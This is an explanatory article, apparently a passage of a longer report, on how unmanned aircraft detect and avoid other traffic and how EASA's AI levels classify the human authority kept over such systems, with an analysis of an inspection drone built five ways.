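# AI levels and human oversight in aircraft detect-and-avoid systems

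## How an unmanned aircraft keeps clear of other traffic

Detect and avoid (DAA) is the equipment and procedures an unmanned aircraft uses to detect other traffic and stay clear of it. On a crewed aircraft, a pilot does this by looking out of the window. An unmanned aircraft uses sensors instead, and software works out which of the surrounding aircraft is a threat. The avoiding maneuver then comes either from a remote pilot, who controls or monitors the aircraft from the ground, or from the aircraft's own flight computer. Regulators have to decide how much of this a machine may do on its own. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies systems that contain AI into levels by how much authority the human keeps. Applying these levels to DAA requires knowing the parts of the task and how many seconds each allows.

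### The duty to see and avoid

In the United States, the eCFR's *Right-of-way rules*, the current online text of the federal regulation, require everyone who operates an aircraft to keep watch, weather permitting, "so as to see and avoid other aircraft". When two aircraft converge at about the same altitude, the one on the other's right has the right of way, and when two meet head-on, both turn right. A pilot who has to give way may not pass over, under or ahead of the other aircraft "unless well clear". A neighboring section, which appears with the Code of Federal Regulations' *Right-of-way rules* (2012), forbids flying close enough to another aircraft to create a collision hazard.

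Neither section gives a distance. Rorie and Fern, in *An Interoperability Concept for Detect and Avoid and Collision Avoidance Systems*, point out that the pilot has to find the other aircraft by eye and judge whether it is a hazard. A remote pilot can't do that. In *Pilot Evaluation of a UAS Detect-and-Avoid System's Effectiveness in Remaining Well Clear*, Santiago and Mueller (2015) describe simulations in which the ground station had a picture from a camera in the aircraft's nose, but they call it a "soda straw" view. Software can't apply a standard that rests on a pilot's judgment either, so engineers needed a number for "well clear".

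Most large aircraft carry a transponder, a radio that answers interrogations with the aircraft's identity and altitude, and many also broadcast their satellite-derived position through a system called ADS-B. Gliders, ultralights and other small aircraft may have neither. Aircraft with a working transponder are called cooperative and the rest non-cooperative. An unmanned aircraft needs radar or cameras to detect the non-cooperative ones.

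The proposed US rule Part 108, which covers routine drone flights beyond the operator's sight, would shift part of the duty to keep clear onto crewed aircraft. Crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position would have to yield to drones in some circumstances, with exceptions around airports, in the busiest controlled airspace and over the most densely populated areas. The final rule is due by December 7, 2026, and according to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* it has been under regulatory review since July 10.

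### One encounter from start to finish

NASA divided collision avoidance for unmanned aircraft into seven functions, which *Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance* (2025) reuses: detect the traffic, track it, evaluate the collision risk, rank the threats, determine a maneuver, command it, and execute it. A simulation by Monk, Rorie and colleagues, in *An Examination of Two Non-Cooperative Detect and Avoid Well Clear Definitions*, shows how these steps use up the available time. Twelve active-duty pilots of unmanned aircraft flew a simulated Shadow, a small-to-medium model, at 8,000 feet against intruders without transponders. In the fastest case, the Shadow flew at 100 knots and the intruder approached head-on at 170 knots.

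The simulated radar had a declaration range, the distance at which it could establish a reliable track, of 3.5 nautical miles. At a combined 270 knots, the two aircraft cover that distance in 47 seconds.

A single radar return gives little information about where an aircraft is going, so the tracker runs successive measurements through a filter that smooths out noise and estimates position and velocity. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes how some systems use only the best source when several sensors detect the same aircraft. Prediction is cruder than tracking, since DAIDALUS, the NASA software in the simulation, assumes that both aircraft will continue in a straight line at their current speed and ignores where either pilot intends to go.

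If the predicted paths come too close, the remote pilot gets an alert. For a preventive alert ("Traffic, Monitor"), the pilot only has to watch the traffic. A corrective alert ("Traffic, Avoid") comes up to 60 seconds before the aircraft would stop being well clear, which leaves time to ask air traffic control for approval. At 30 seconds it becomes a warning alert ("Traffic, Maneuver Now"), and the pilot turns before telling the controller. In the head-on case, the radar detects the intruder only about 42 seconds before the aircraft would stop being well clear, so the pilot has about 12 seconds to get approval. Across the scripted encounters, corrective alerts lasted 23 seconds on average under the definition of well clear later adopted in the US standard.

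Colored bands on the display mark the headings and altitudes that would lead to a conflict, and the pilot picks a value outside them. Wang, Wu and Monk report in *Detect-and-Avoid Maneuver Planning* that pilots usually take the smaller turn. If a right turn of 10 degrees would clear the conflict and a left turn would need 30, most pilots turn right, going a few degrees past the edge of the band. The pilot then types in the new heading or drags a marker to it, and the command goes to the aircraft by radio. The simulated Shadow turned at 7 degrees per second but climbed at only 500 feet per minute. It would need 54 seconds to gain 450 feet, which is why an aircraft like this mostly avoids traffic by turning.

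After avoiding an intruder, the unmanned aircraft has to get back on course, and the intruder may be in the way. Wang and colleagues computed the optimal path out and back for 126 encounters. In most of them, that path turned toward the side the intruder came from. Pilots in earlier NASA simulations did so in only about three quarters of their turns. Detect-and-avoid standards focus on the avoidance maneuver and not on what follows it, according to *Analyzing the Closed-Loop Performance of Detect-And-Avoid Systems* (2023). Katz and colleagues still list automatic return to the flight path as ongoing work.

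A small delivery drone has only seconds to do all this. *DAA for an Autonomous Delivery Drone* (Callari, Kamon and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Amazon Prime Air, assumes that the drone can reliably detect aircraft without ADS-B only when they are less than a kilometer away. The drone may leave its planned path by a few tens of meters at most, because there are obstacles below and other drones alongside. It commits to one preprogrammed maneuver, in which it moves to the edge of the permitted space, stays there while the intruder passes, and returns. It chooses only the direction of the maneuver. A camera measures direction much better than distance, so the point where the intruder should pass is uncertain. The better policy steers away from the whole plane in which the intruder is likely to be. In simulated encounters with crewed aircraft, it substantially outperformed the more obvious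 policy of steering directly away from the expected passing point.

### Well clear and near mid-air collision

Santiago and Mueller define "well clear" as a distance that would not normally cause either aircraft to start a collision avoidance maneuver. The boundary has to lie outside the range at which another aircraft's collision avoidance system activates, yet be close enough that unmanned aircraft don't disrupt traffic with needless detours. Their experiments used 0.8 nautical miles, 400 feet and 40 seconds. RTCA, the US body that writes avionics standards, set different values in its DAA standard, DO-365. Wang and colleagues give those values for en route flight. The last row of the table adds the near mid-air collision (NMAC), a miss so close that safety studies use it as a proxy for a collision.

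| Boundary | Horizontal | Vertical | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well clear of cooperative aircraft | 4,000 ft | 450 ft | 35 s |
| Well clear of non-cooperative aircraft | 2,200 ft | 450 ft | none |
| NMAC | 500 ft | 100 ft | none |

An aircraft loses well clear only when all the values in a row of the table fall below their limits at once. The horizontal value is the predicted miss distance, and the time value is roughly the time left until the closest point of approach. Time matters because two aircraft closing at 270 knots cover 2.6 nautical miles in 35 seconds, about four times the 4,000-foot horizontal limit. DAA alerts are based on predictions one to two minutes ahead.

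The boundary for non-cooperative traffic can be smaller because an aircraft without a transponder cannot carry a collision avoidance system, as Monk and colleagues note. RTCA's committee had sized the larger boundary partly to keep unmanned aircraft from setting off collision avoidance alarms in airliners. The smaller boundary also gives a short-range radar more time to produce an alert. *Analyzing the Closed-Loop Performance of Detect-And-Avoid Systems* examined a system for small drones in which the horizontal distance from crewed aircraft is 2,000 feet.

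Losing well clear is often harmless. *Dynamic Control Allocation between Onboard and Delayed Remote Control* (2021) scores the severity of a loss by combining how far an intruder comes inside the well-clear boundary with how long it stays there. Scores below 2 count as benign and scores above 10 as significant. A near midair collision (NMAC) is more serious, though Katz and colleagues put the chance that one results in an actual collision below one in ten.

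*Remote ID for separation provision and multi-agent navigation* (2023) traces the NMAC figures to a 1969 study group of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The group studied about 4,500 near misses from the previous year and relied on the distances that pilots reported. The figures have worked well for crewed aviation, but 500 feet probably doesn't mean much for a drone with a one-meter wingspan, and researchers have proposed smaller volumes for small aircraft.

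### Guidance and resolution advisories

DAA has two functions that leave the pilot very different amounts of choice. Remain-well-clear guidance is advisory. It shows which headings and altitudes to avoid, and the pilot decides what to do, usually after talking to the controller. Collision avoidance is the last resort and is active mainly in the final minute. It issues a resolution advisory (RA), an instruction to fly a specific maneuver such as "climb". Rorie and Fern state that the pilot must comply within five seconds unless that would endanger the aircraft.

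An RA also takes precedence over air traffic control instructions. Controllers stop giving an aircraft separation instructions once they know its crew is following an RA. In 2002, two airliners collided over Überlingen, Germany, after one crew followed the controller's instruction instead of an RA telling it to do the opposite.

Putting both functions on one ground station can give the pilot conflicting instructions. When the aircraft can no longer stay well clear, the bands fill the whole display and stop being useful, so NASA researchers added guidance for regaining well clear, which highlights a narrow range of headings or altitudes. That guidance might suggest a climb seconds before an RA requires a descent. An RTCA workshop resolved this by suppressing the vertical part of the guidance against cooperative traffic and always showing any RA that requires a maneuver. TCAS, the collision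 avoidance system that airliners carry, still cannot detect aircraft without transponders and could in principle direct the pilot toward one.

### How ACAS X chooses an advisory

TCAS uses rules to project both flight paths forward in straight lines and, if they come too close, to compare a standard climb with a standard descent, allowing five seconds for the pilot to react. It chooses the direction that gives more vertical separation, then the gentlest maneuver in that direction that gives enough. Katz and colleagues cite modeling in which TCAS cuts collision risk by a factor of about 8 if one aircraft has it, and about 62 if both have it and both crews follow its instructions. But the rules are hard to change without side effects, and they produce many unnecessary alerts in dense traffic.

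ACAS X, which the FAA began developing around 2010 to succeed TCAS II, replaces its predecessor's rules with a table of numbers. Its designers start with a model of how an encounter can unfold. For vertical maneuvers, five values describe each situation: the altitude difference, the climb rates of the two aircraft, the previous advisory, and the time until they lose horizontal separation. The model gives the intruder small random accelerations and varies how soon the pilot responds, so each situation can lead to many others, each with a probability.

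The designers then assign a large penalty to a collision and small penalties to issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory. Suppose, for illustration, that the penalty is 1,000 for a collision and 1 for an advisory. If the chance of collision is 2 percent without an advisory and 0.1 percent with a climb advisory, the expected penalty is 20 without the advisory and 2 with it, so the system issues it. If the chances are 0.05 and 0.01 percent, the expected penalties are 0.5 and 1.1, so the system issues no advisory, which is how ACAS X limits nuisance alerts.

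A real encounter involves a series of such choices, so the computation runs backward from the moment of collision. For each situation *s* and advisory *a* it finds

Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · min Q(s′, a′)

Here c is the immediate cost, P is the probability of each next situation s′, and the minimum is the cost of the best advisory a′ available there. These values are calculated and stored before the aircraft flies, so in flight the computer only looks them up. Because its sensors can't determine the situation exactly, it averages the values over the plausible situations and selects the advisory with the lowest expected cost. When there are several intruders, it selects the maneuver with the least bad worst case.

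The optimal table has some results that would surprise a pilot. It gives no advisory when a collision is so close that neither climbing nor descending would help. When an intruder is at nearly the same altitude but still some way off, it can be better to wait until it is clear which aircraft will end up higher.

The ACAS X family has a version for each kind of aircraft. ACAS Xa replaces TCAS on airliners and gives only vertical advisories. ACAS Xu is for larger unmanned aircraft, and ACAS sXu is for drones of up to 55 pounds. Many of these aircraft climb poorly, so both versions can also order turns. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) describes the horizontal table of ACAS Xu as taking seven inputs and returning one of five results: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. ACAS Xr is for helicopters, and *A Survey of Security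 Challenges and Solutions for Advanced Air Mobility* (2026) predicts that its use will extend to air taxis.

None of this requires machine learning. The table comes from an optimization over a human-written model. Because the table is large, researchers have trained neural networks to reproduce it in less memory. Using one would replace the table with a learned component.

### When both aircraft have a system

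If two aircraft's systems chose maneuvers independently, both might choose to climb. TCAS and ACAS X prevent this by letting the aircraft with the lower transponder address select its advisory first and send the other a restriction, such as "Do Not Climb". The other aircraft may then choose any advisory the restriction permits. ACAS X rules out incompatible advisories by adding a very large penalty to them.

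Vertical maneuvers are easy to coordinate because one aircraft climbs and the other descends, but turns are harder. Two aircraft meeting head-on should turn in the same direction, for example each to its own right, while in an overtake they should turn in opposite directions. The answer is less clear for crossing paths, and ACAS Xu has a separate precomputed table for choosing the coordination message.

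An unmanned aircraft whose avoidance system only advises turns can still interfere with the other aircraft's maneuver if it happens to climb or descend at the same time. Londner (2015), in *Interoperability of Horizontal and Vertical Resolution Advisories*, tested this in several million simulated encounters, deliberately assuming that the unmanned aircraft would change its vertical speed toward the crewed aircraft's intended path when it received its first advisory to turn. In one example, it began climbing at 1,500 feet per minute while the airliner was climbing to avoid it, causing a near mid-air collision (NMAC). When the unmanned aircraft instead had to avoid vertical movement that conflicted with the airliner's maneuver, it leveled off and the two passed safely. With this one-sided coordination, collision risk was lower than in an encounter with an ordinary aircraft that had no avoidance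 system, at every vertical speed Londner tested.

### The radio link

A remote pilot controls the aircraft over a radio link, which a pilot on board does not need. Sending traffic data to the ground and commands back to the aircraft takes time. A short delay is tolerable for remain-well-clear guidance, which comes a minute or more ahead, but for a resolution advisory (RA) it uses up part of the five seconds the pilot has to respond.

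Lost link is the loss of the radio connection through which the remote pilot commands the aircraft. Bands on a ground display are then useless, because they show a range of options and the pilot can no longer command the aircraft to follow one. Wang and colleagues name lost link as a case that requires automated DAA, with guidance that selects a single maneuver and probably also plans the way back. The aircraft must also fly that maneuver without waiting for a command, which is called automatic execution.

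Even with a working link, a person may not have time to respond. Monk and colleagues cite flight tests in which small radar and cameras together established a reliable track at about one nautical mile. At 270 knots, the speed in the head-on case, that leaves 13 seconds for a person to notice the conflict, choose a response and send it. Monk and colleagues judged this too short for a human operator and noted that researchers studying such sensors had to assume an autonomous system. Yet they expected that any aircraft entering US airspace in the near term would need a human to perform the DAA function.

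## The AI levels and the authority each leaves to the human

Detect-and-avoid arrangements range from a remote pilot deciding on every avoiding turn to the aircraft avoiding traffic with no human involved. EASA's AI levels sort these arrangements by the highest authority the system can hold. The levels apply to air traffic control, maintenance and airports as well as to aircraft, and EASA explains them with examples such as automatic landings and radio frequencies.

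EASA sets out the AI levels in Issue 02 of its concept paper on AI (March 2024), which presents the regulator's thinking before there are binding rules. At Level 1, the system assists a human, who makes the decisions. At Level 2, the system can select and carry out actions itself, but the human can override it at any time. At Level 3, the system has full authority to decide and act, and a human either monitors it remotely or takes no part. The levels follow the order in which most companies in the industry plan to introduce AI, starting with assisting functions and adding more autonomy last.

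### Four functions a machine can take over

EASA built the scheme on a model that the human-factors researchers Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000. They started from four stages in which people process information and matched each stage with a function that a machine can perform. In EASA's summary, the functions are:

- Information acquisition: sensing and registering input data.
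- Information analysis: the work that memory and inference do in a person.
- Decision-making: selecting one of several alternatives.
- Action implementation: carrying out the choice.

An automatic landing involves all four functions. Instruments measure the aircraft's height and position, and software works out whether it is on a safe path. The pilot or the software then chooses whether to land or to go around, meaning to break off the approach and climb away, and the controls move to carry out that choice. Designers can automate each function to a different degree. One aircraft might do all the measuring and analysis and leave the choice to the pilot, while another might fly the maneuver itself after the pilot chooses.

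EASA reduced these four settings to one label per system. It drew on HARVIS, a research project that used the model in 2019 to distinguish automation that supports a human from automation that performs a function by itself. EASA then divided the second kind by how closely a human monitors it and how much the human can still change. Acquiring and analysing information are both Level 1A, help with decisions is Level 1B, and automatic decisions and actions begin at Level 2A.

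### The levels

The table lists the six levels in Issue 02, plus Level 0, which comes from a paper that EASA (2026) presented to Asia-Pacific aviation authorities in September. The end user is the person who works with the system in operation, such as a pilot or air traffic controller.

| Level | EASA's name | Function given to the system | Authority of the end user | EASA's example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
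| 0 | Non-decisional information automation | Acquires and analyzes information, with no direct user interaction and no link to a decision | Not stated | None |
| 1A | Human augmentation | Supports information acquisition and analysis | Full | Sorting or predicting information for the user |
| 1B | Human assistance | Supports decision-making | Full | Suggesting a radio frequency |
| 2A | Human-AI cooperation | Directed decision and automatic action | Full | Automatic landing that the pilot can break off |
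| 2B | Human-AI collaboration | Supervised automatic decision and action | Partial | Virtual co-pilot |
| 3A | Safeguarded advanced automation | Safeguarded automatic decision and action | Limited, upon alerting | Operator of a drone fleet who ends one flight after an alert |
| 3B | Non-supervised advanced automation | Non-supervised automatic decision and action | Not applicable | None |

The origin of Level 0 is a little unclear. In the September paper, EASA attributes four levels to its AI Roadmap 2.0 of May 2023. But in Issue 02, published ten months after the Roadmap, EASA counts three general levels in the Roadmap and doesn't include a Level 0. Level 0 was probably added later, since it also appears in the June 2026 draft of Issue 03.

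### Directed, supervised, safeguarded and non-supervised

EASA defines authority as the ability to make decisions without needing the approval of the other member of the team, which consists of the human and the system. Four terms in the table describe how a system may decide or act automatically. Each of them fixes what the end user must be able to do:

- Directed: the user can actively monitor the system's tasks, cross-check every decision and intervene in every action. The user has full authority.
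- Supervised: the user can actively monitor the system's tasks and intervene in every action. The system takes some decisions and carries out some actions "in a relative independence", and both members keep a shared awareness of the situation. The user has partial authority.
- Safeguarded: the user can oversee the operation and override the system for selected decisions and actions, when safety or security requires it and upon an alert. The user has limited authority, but may go back to partial or full authority depending on the planned operation and on what happens during it.
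- Non-supervised: no end user is involved, so nobody can override the system.

At the directed level, the user can check every decision. At the supervised level, the user can no longer do so but can still stop every action. At the safeguarded level, the user can no longer stop every action either, and waits for an alert instead of watching continuously.

The definition of authority fits Level 2A awkwardly. Suppose an automatic landing system reaches decision height, the point at which a pilot must either land or go around, and decides to continue the landing without asking for approval, unless the pilot intervenes. EASA puts this case at Level 2A, where the pilot has full authority, because the pilot monitors the whole landing and can go around regardless of what the system has chosen. EASA therefore treats the chance to object as equivalent to a request for permission. That is reasonable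 if the pilot has time to check the decision, but EASA's four definitions set no minimum time, and the head-on encounter with a short-range sensor described earlier left only 13 seconds in total.

Authority also affects who is accountable for the outcome. Accountability at Levels 1 and 2 stays as it is in current practice, and at Level 2, according to EASA, the end user "consistently remains accountable". Level 3 transfers authority to the system, and EASA left the consequences to later guidance. EASA had not settled this by September 2026, when it suggested that national authorities ask applicants who remains responsible for a decision under advanced automation.

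The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, objects to transferring decision-making authority to AI at all. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, a trade-press article on the proposed rules, it insists that human operators remain the sole decision-making authority. It also warns against rules that could be read as giving AI systems operational authority, "even limited", in safety-critical work. Taken literally, this position would allow Level 1 but exclude Level 2B, where the user has only partial authority, and Level 3. Whether it would allow Level 2A depends on whether pilots regard a landing they can break off as their own decision.

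### Where one level ends and the next begins

Level 1A covers anything that improves what the user perceives or understands, including sorting incoming information, combining it and predicting how it will develop. A system moves from Level 1A to Level 1B when it helps the user choose a course of action. It may show all the options or only some of them, and EASA accepts that there may be just two, as when a pilot either confirms a suggested radio frequency or changes it. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) describes FOR-DEC AI, a system from Kairós Aeroespacial that helps crews organize information and compare options. The company says, "The pilot remains the decision-maker," which would make it Level 1B.

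A system moves from Level 1B to 2A when it decides or acts automatically. EASA's examples include an automatic landing and an assistant that configures the aircraft for the approach. The assistant is Level 2A even though the pilot has made the decision and the system only carries it out.

In its overview of the levels, EASA writes that the end user implements all actions at Level 1. In the detailed rules, however, it notes that a Level 1 system may implement actions automatically, depending on the planned operation, and that this does not affect its level. A company whose drone proposes an avoiding turn, waits for the pilot to accept it and then flies it could therefore argue for either 1B or 2A. The two passages could be reconciled if a conventional part of the system, such as an ordinary autopilot, performs the Level 1 action, because the classification leaves out tasks given to parts without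 machine learning. EASA does not spell this out.

Levels 2A and 2B both allow automatic decisions and actions. A Level 2B system can also take over some of the authority to decide, share its awareness of the situation with the human, and redistribute tasks during the work. EASA's example is a virtual co-pilot in an aircraft with a reduced crew. The pilot and the virtual co-pilot have common goals, divide the tasks between them, and can change their strategy by talking in ordinary language. A machine that makes its own decisions under supervision but can't discuss them or trade tasks meets only part of the Level 2B description.

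EASA calls the ability to intervene in every decision or action a "strong prerequisite" for Level 2. At Level 3A, the user no longer has that ability and can override the system only where safety requires it. In EASA's example, an operator supervises a fleet of drones and terminates the operation of one of them after an alert. EASA also describes Level 3A as a system under "remote monitoring", but a drone's pilot is on the ground at every level, so for drones the levels have to be distinguished by the extent of the override.

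Level 3B differs from Level 3A in that no end user is in the loop. EASA described this boundary as provisional and planned to refine it in its Level 3 guidance. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that humans can override a Level 3A system but not a Level 3B system. This is correct, but humans can also override a Level 2 system, and more fully, so the presence of an override does not show whether a system belongs at Level 2 or Level 3A.

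### How a company classifies its system

The company applying for approval proposes the AI level and has to justify it. It starts by listing the end users, with their roles, responsibilities and expected skills, and the high-level tasks each performs with the system. It then writes a concept of operations, which describes who does what in which conditions, including when the system isn't working properly. In a functional analysis, it breaks down the system's work and assigns each function to a component. The company compares the system with the table only after these steps, following five rules set by EASA.

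Only a system with at least one machine learning model gets an AI level. Such a model, or learned component, gets its behavior from training on data or in simulation rather than from written rules. The rest of the system may be mostly conventional equipment. An autopilot that follows written rules has no AI level, however long it flies without help, so the lack of a level does not indicate how much a human is doing.

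The company must classify the system by the high-level task rather than by its individual functions. Suppose a camera system recommends a runway to the pilot, and one of its learned functions cleans up the images. Nobody supervises that function, so on its own it might look like Level 3B. But the pilot and the system are choosing a runway together, which makes the system Level 1B. EASA wants to keep companies from assigning too high a level because of functions that no user was meant to supervise. Tasks that the human performs alone don't count either.

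The company has to consider everything the system can do, and if several levels apply, the highest one counts. A system that can act under supervision is Level 2B, even if it only gives advice on most flights.

A system's AI level stays the same during operation. EASA contrasts this with ordinary scales of automation, on which a system can move up or down between phases of flight or after a failure. A Level 3A system remains Level 3A even while a human has temporarily taken back full authority. The AI level therefore describes the most a system can do, and an investigator could not use it to determine who was in control at a particular moment.

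If the company is unsure which level applies, it should assume the higher one. For the system that waits for a pilot to accept and then acts, this would favor 2A.

The rule about high-level tasks tends to lower the resulting level, while the rules about the highest level and about doubt tend to raise it. The level also depends much on how the company words the task. The same learned component may serve both "recognize the runway", which sounds like Level 1A, and "land the aircraft", which sounds like Level 2 or above. EASA limits this choice of wording by requiring companies to describe tasks at the highest level at which the human and the system interact.

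The level then helps determine which of the concept paper's objectives the company has to meet. It does not measure danger, since misleading advice from a Level 1B system could do more harm than a Level 2A system that automates something trivial. EASA handles danger separately, through an assurance level that depends on how serious a failure would be, and it initially excludes learned components from the most critical functions.

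### The legal standing of the scheme

None of the documents that contain the levels is binding law. EASA (2020) presented its first AI Roadmap as "an initial proposal" for discussion with industry and governments, and defined AI as "any technology that appears to emulate the performance of a human". EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) adopted a wider definition from the draft of the EU's AI Act. This definition covers machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based systems, and statistical approaches, including "search and optimisation methods". It could even cover the optimization used to produce the ACAS X table. However, Issue 02 covers only machine learning, so the wider definition did not extend the levels to other techniques.

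EASA states that Issue 02 is not yet "definitive or detailed guidance". Until there are rules, companies can use it to prepare for approval, and EASA can refer to it in individual certification projects. In the 2023 Roadmap, EASA reported that it was already applying its first two concept papers to certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements written for a particular project. Issue 02 does not cover Level 3, reinforcement learning, or systems that continue to learn after approval.

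The rules are still at the proposal stage. On November 10, 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, a Notice of Proposed Amendment, which is a draft for public comment. EASA describes it as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the AI Act. Article 108 of that Act requires aviation rules to take account of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The proposal is the first product of a rulemaking task that builds on Issue 02, according to the task's terms of reference, EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* reports that the proposal covers Levels 1 and 2 and both supervised and unsupervised machine learning. EASA told Halldale that the proposed approach classifies AI systems by their authority, so it retains the central idea of the levels.

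NPA 2025-07 is a general framework, and a second proposal is meant to connect it to the existing rules for each area of aviation. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2026) says the second proposal was planned for 2026. On September 10, 2026, Ryan reported that the comment period on NPA 2025-07 had ended in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses or the second proposal.

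### What the draft of Issue 03 changes

EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper in June, with comments due by August 12. It is the last concept paper planned under Roadmap 2.0. It extends the guidance to Level 3 and to more techniques, including symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit knowledge, and reinforcement learning, which learns from rewards by trial and error. At Level 3, the end user may be "either remotely present, or not present during the operation", according to the announcement.

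An unsigned blog post, *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), gives a secondhand summary of the draft's opening chapters, including its definitions. By this account, the draft has four main levels, starting with Level 0 for systems that process information in the background. A system moves from Level 0 to Level 1 when a user has direct contact with it, but this does not change who makes the decisions. Levels 1A to 3B stay in the same order.

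Issue 02 used "human-AI teaming" for all of Level 2. According to the blog post, the draft reserves the term for Level 2B, where the human and the system pursue a shared goal, while a Level 2A system helps the human reach the human's own goal. The post also describes the human at Level 2B as "predominantly responsible". If EASA uses that phrase, it has moved away from Issue 02, in which the user remained accountable throughout Level 2.

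The larger change is to Level 3, where the draft reportedly introduces two forms of oversight. In remote oversight, a person intervenes only when the system raises an alert, much as in the Issue 02 definition of "safeguarded". In delegated oversight, a separate "operational oversight system" imitates a human monitor. According to the blog post, EASA designed both to satisfy Article 14 of the AI Act, which requires effective human oversight. It is hard to see how one machine monitoring another meets that requirement, unless the human's role is to design and approve the monitoring machine beforehand. Under the Issue 02 definitions, an operation with no end user is non-supervised, even if other equipment monitors it.

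The draft may also bring more systems into the scheme. Issue 02 gives a level only to systems with machine learning, while the draft covers systems that draw their own inferences from a knowledge base. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, traditional programs, in which a human has written every rule, remain a separate category.

### When the higher levels might win approval

Mitchell, a flight-school manager, told Halldale that EASA expects no Level 2 or Level 3A system to be approved before 2035, and expects Level 3B systems to be approved in 2050. He advised flight schools to concentrate on Level 1 in the meantime. The dates are his account of EASA's expectations. EASA also answers questions in the article but gives no approval dates.

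Both Roadmaps include a chapter on timing, but EASA intended to revise them as the technology and its own experience developed. It planned to amend the first Roadmap every year, and the second version appeared three years later. A forecast for 2050 based on either one therefore deserves little confidence.

In March 2024, EASA expected to publish a guidance document on Level 3 within two years. The draft came out three months late, and EASA was still calling it "proposed" in September 2026. NPA 2025-07 already includes Level 2, so EASA is preparing the rules for that level well before the date Mitchell gives. His date could still be right, because a company would still have to build a Level 2 system and show that it meets the rules.

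## Which level a detect-and-avoid function falls into

EASA explains its AI levels with landings, radio frequencies and a supervised drone fleet, but none of the examples in its classification rules is an avoidance maneuver. Five possible designs for one inspection drone show where detect-and-avoid (DAA) functions fall. Every design includes a neural network, because a drone without a learned component gets no AI level.

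### One drone in five designs

| Design | What the drone does | Level | Authority left to the human | Basis for the level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic marking | A camera network marks other aircraft on the pilot's display | 1A | Full: the pilot judges the threat and chooses the maneuver | Interpretation of EASA's definition |
| Maneuver ranking | A network ranks the possible turns and climbs | 1B | Full: the pilot picks one or flies something else | Interpretation of EASA's definition |
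| Watched maneuver | A network picks a maneuver and the drone flies it while the pilot watches | 2A or 2B | Full at 2A, partial at 2B: the pilot can stop the maneuver | Interpretation; EASA's nearest example is automatic landing |
| Fleet alert | Each drone avoids traffic by itself and alerts a supervisor only when needed | 3A | Limited: the supervisor can override after an alert | EASA's drone-fleet example, extended to avoidance |
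| No human | The drone avoids traffic and there is nobody to alert | 3B | None | Interpretation of EASA's definition |

Only the fleet entry is based on an EASA example for drones, and even it goes a little beyond that example. EASA's supervisor ends one drone's flight after an alert, which is simpler than choosing a better maneuver for it.

The traffic-marking design stays at Level 1A even if the network also predicts where the other aircraft will be in 30 seconds. The colored bands of remain-well-clear guidance would be Level 1B if a learned component computed them, because they help the pilot choose a heading.

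A resolution advisory (RA) is harder to classify, since it gives the pilot a single maneuver. A learned system that issued RAs for a pilot to fly would probably still be Level 1B, like EASA's example of a system that suggests one radio frequency. But the pilot has only seconds to comply with an RA and has little left to decide.

### Two unclear passages about Level 2

The table lists two possible levels for the watched maneuver, partly because Issue 02 is unclear about who acts at Level 1 and who decides at Level 2A.

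A drone that proposes a right turn and flies it once the pilot accepts could be Level 1B or 2A, because a note in Issue 02 allows automatic action at Level 1. If the note covers only action by a conventional autopilot, the drone is 1B when such an autopilot flies the turn and 2A when a learned component does.

One of EASA's examples counts against this reading, though. EASA classifies an assistant that configures an aircraft for landing as 2A, and that assistant would presumably also work through conventional equipment. The pilot does the same thing in either case, so it would be odd for the level to depend on the autopilot.

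The other problem is the word "directed". EASA's table describes Level 2A as a "directed decision" with automatic action and uses "automatic decision" only from 2B upward, but its text on the boundaries attributes automatic decisions to both 2A and 2B. EASA introduces "directed" as one of four kinds of automatic function and defines it by the user's ability to cross-check every decision. A directed decision is therefore an automatic decision that the pilot can check, so a drone that chooses its own turns could still be 2A.

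This clears up the wording but makes the level depend on how much warning the pilot gets. With a minute's warning, a pilot can compare the drone's choice with the traffic display. In the head-on case with a short-range sensor, the pilot has 13 seconds and might stop a turn, but could hardly check whether it was the right one. That fits EASA's definition of "supervised", which belongs to 2B. But a 2B system is also supposed to share its awareness of the situation and redistribute tasks, and a drone that only turns away from traffic does neither. A company in doubt has to assume the higher level, so the same software could be 2A with a long-range radar and 2B with a small camera.

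EASA's announcement of Proposed Issue 03 mentions neither problem. The draft reportedly requires a shared goal at Level 2B, but that would not help much here, because avoiding a collision could count as a shared goal or as the pilot's own.

The paper that EASA presented in September 2026, after it released the draft, offers a better clue. It describes Level 2 systems as performing "automatic decisions or actions under human oversight". The "or" would put the drone that waits for acceptance at Level 2, and it is consistent with automatic decisions at 2A. But this is a one-line summary written for other authorities, and a company could not rely on it against the detailed note in Issue 02.

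### Whether the level tracks autonomy

Although EASA associates Level 3 with "more autonomy of the machine", the AI level is not a clear measure of autonomy. The word has no agreed meaning, as Mishra and Palanisamy (2023) point out in *Autonomous Advanced Aerial Mobility*. They see the industry converging on a distinction in which automation carries out predefined steps within set limits, while an autonomous system performs well under significant uncertainty and copes with failures without outside help. For DAA, a narrower sense is enough: a drone is more autonomous the more of the task it performs without a human who can check or stop it.

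The claim that the AI level tracks autonomy in this sense needs three premises:

- Two drones that behave alike and leave the human the same role get the same level.
- The human keeps the authority that goes with the level throughout the flight.
- The level takes in every step from detection to maneuver, whatever technology performs it.

Each of these runs into trouble with a realistic DAA system.

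### The same advisory from a table and from a network

If a manufacturer connects the precomputed ACAS X table to an autopilot and lets the drone fly each advisory without waiting for a command, the drone avoids collisions on its own. The detect-and-avoid function still has no AI level, because nothing in it uses machine learning.

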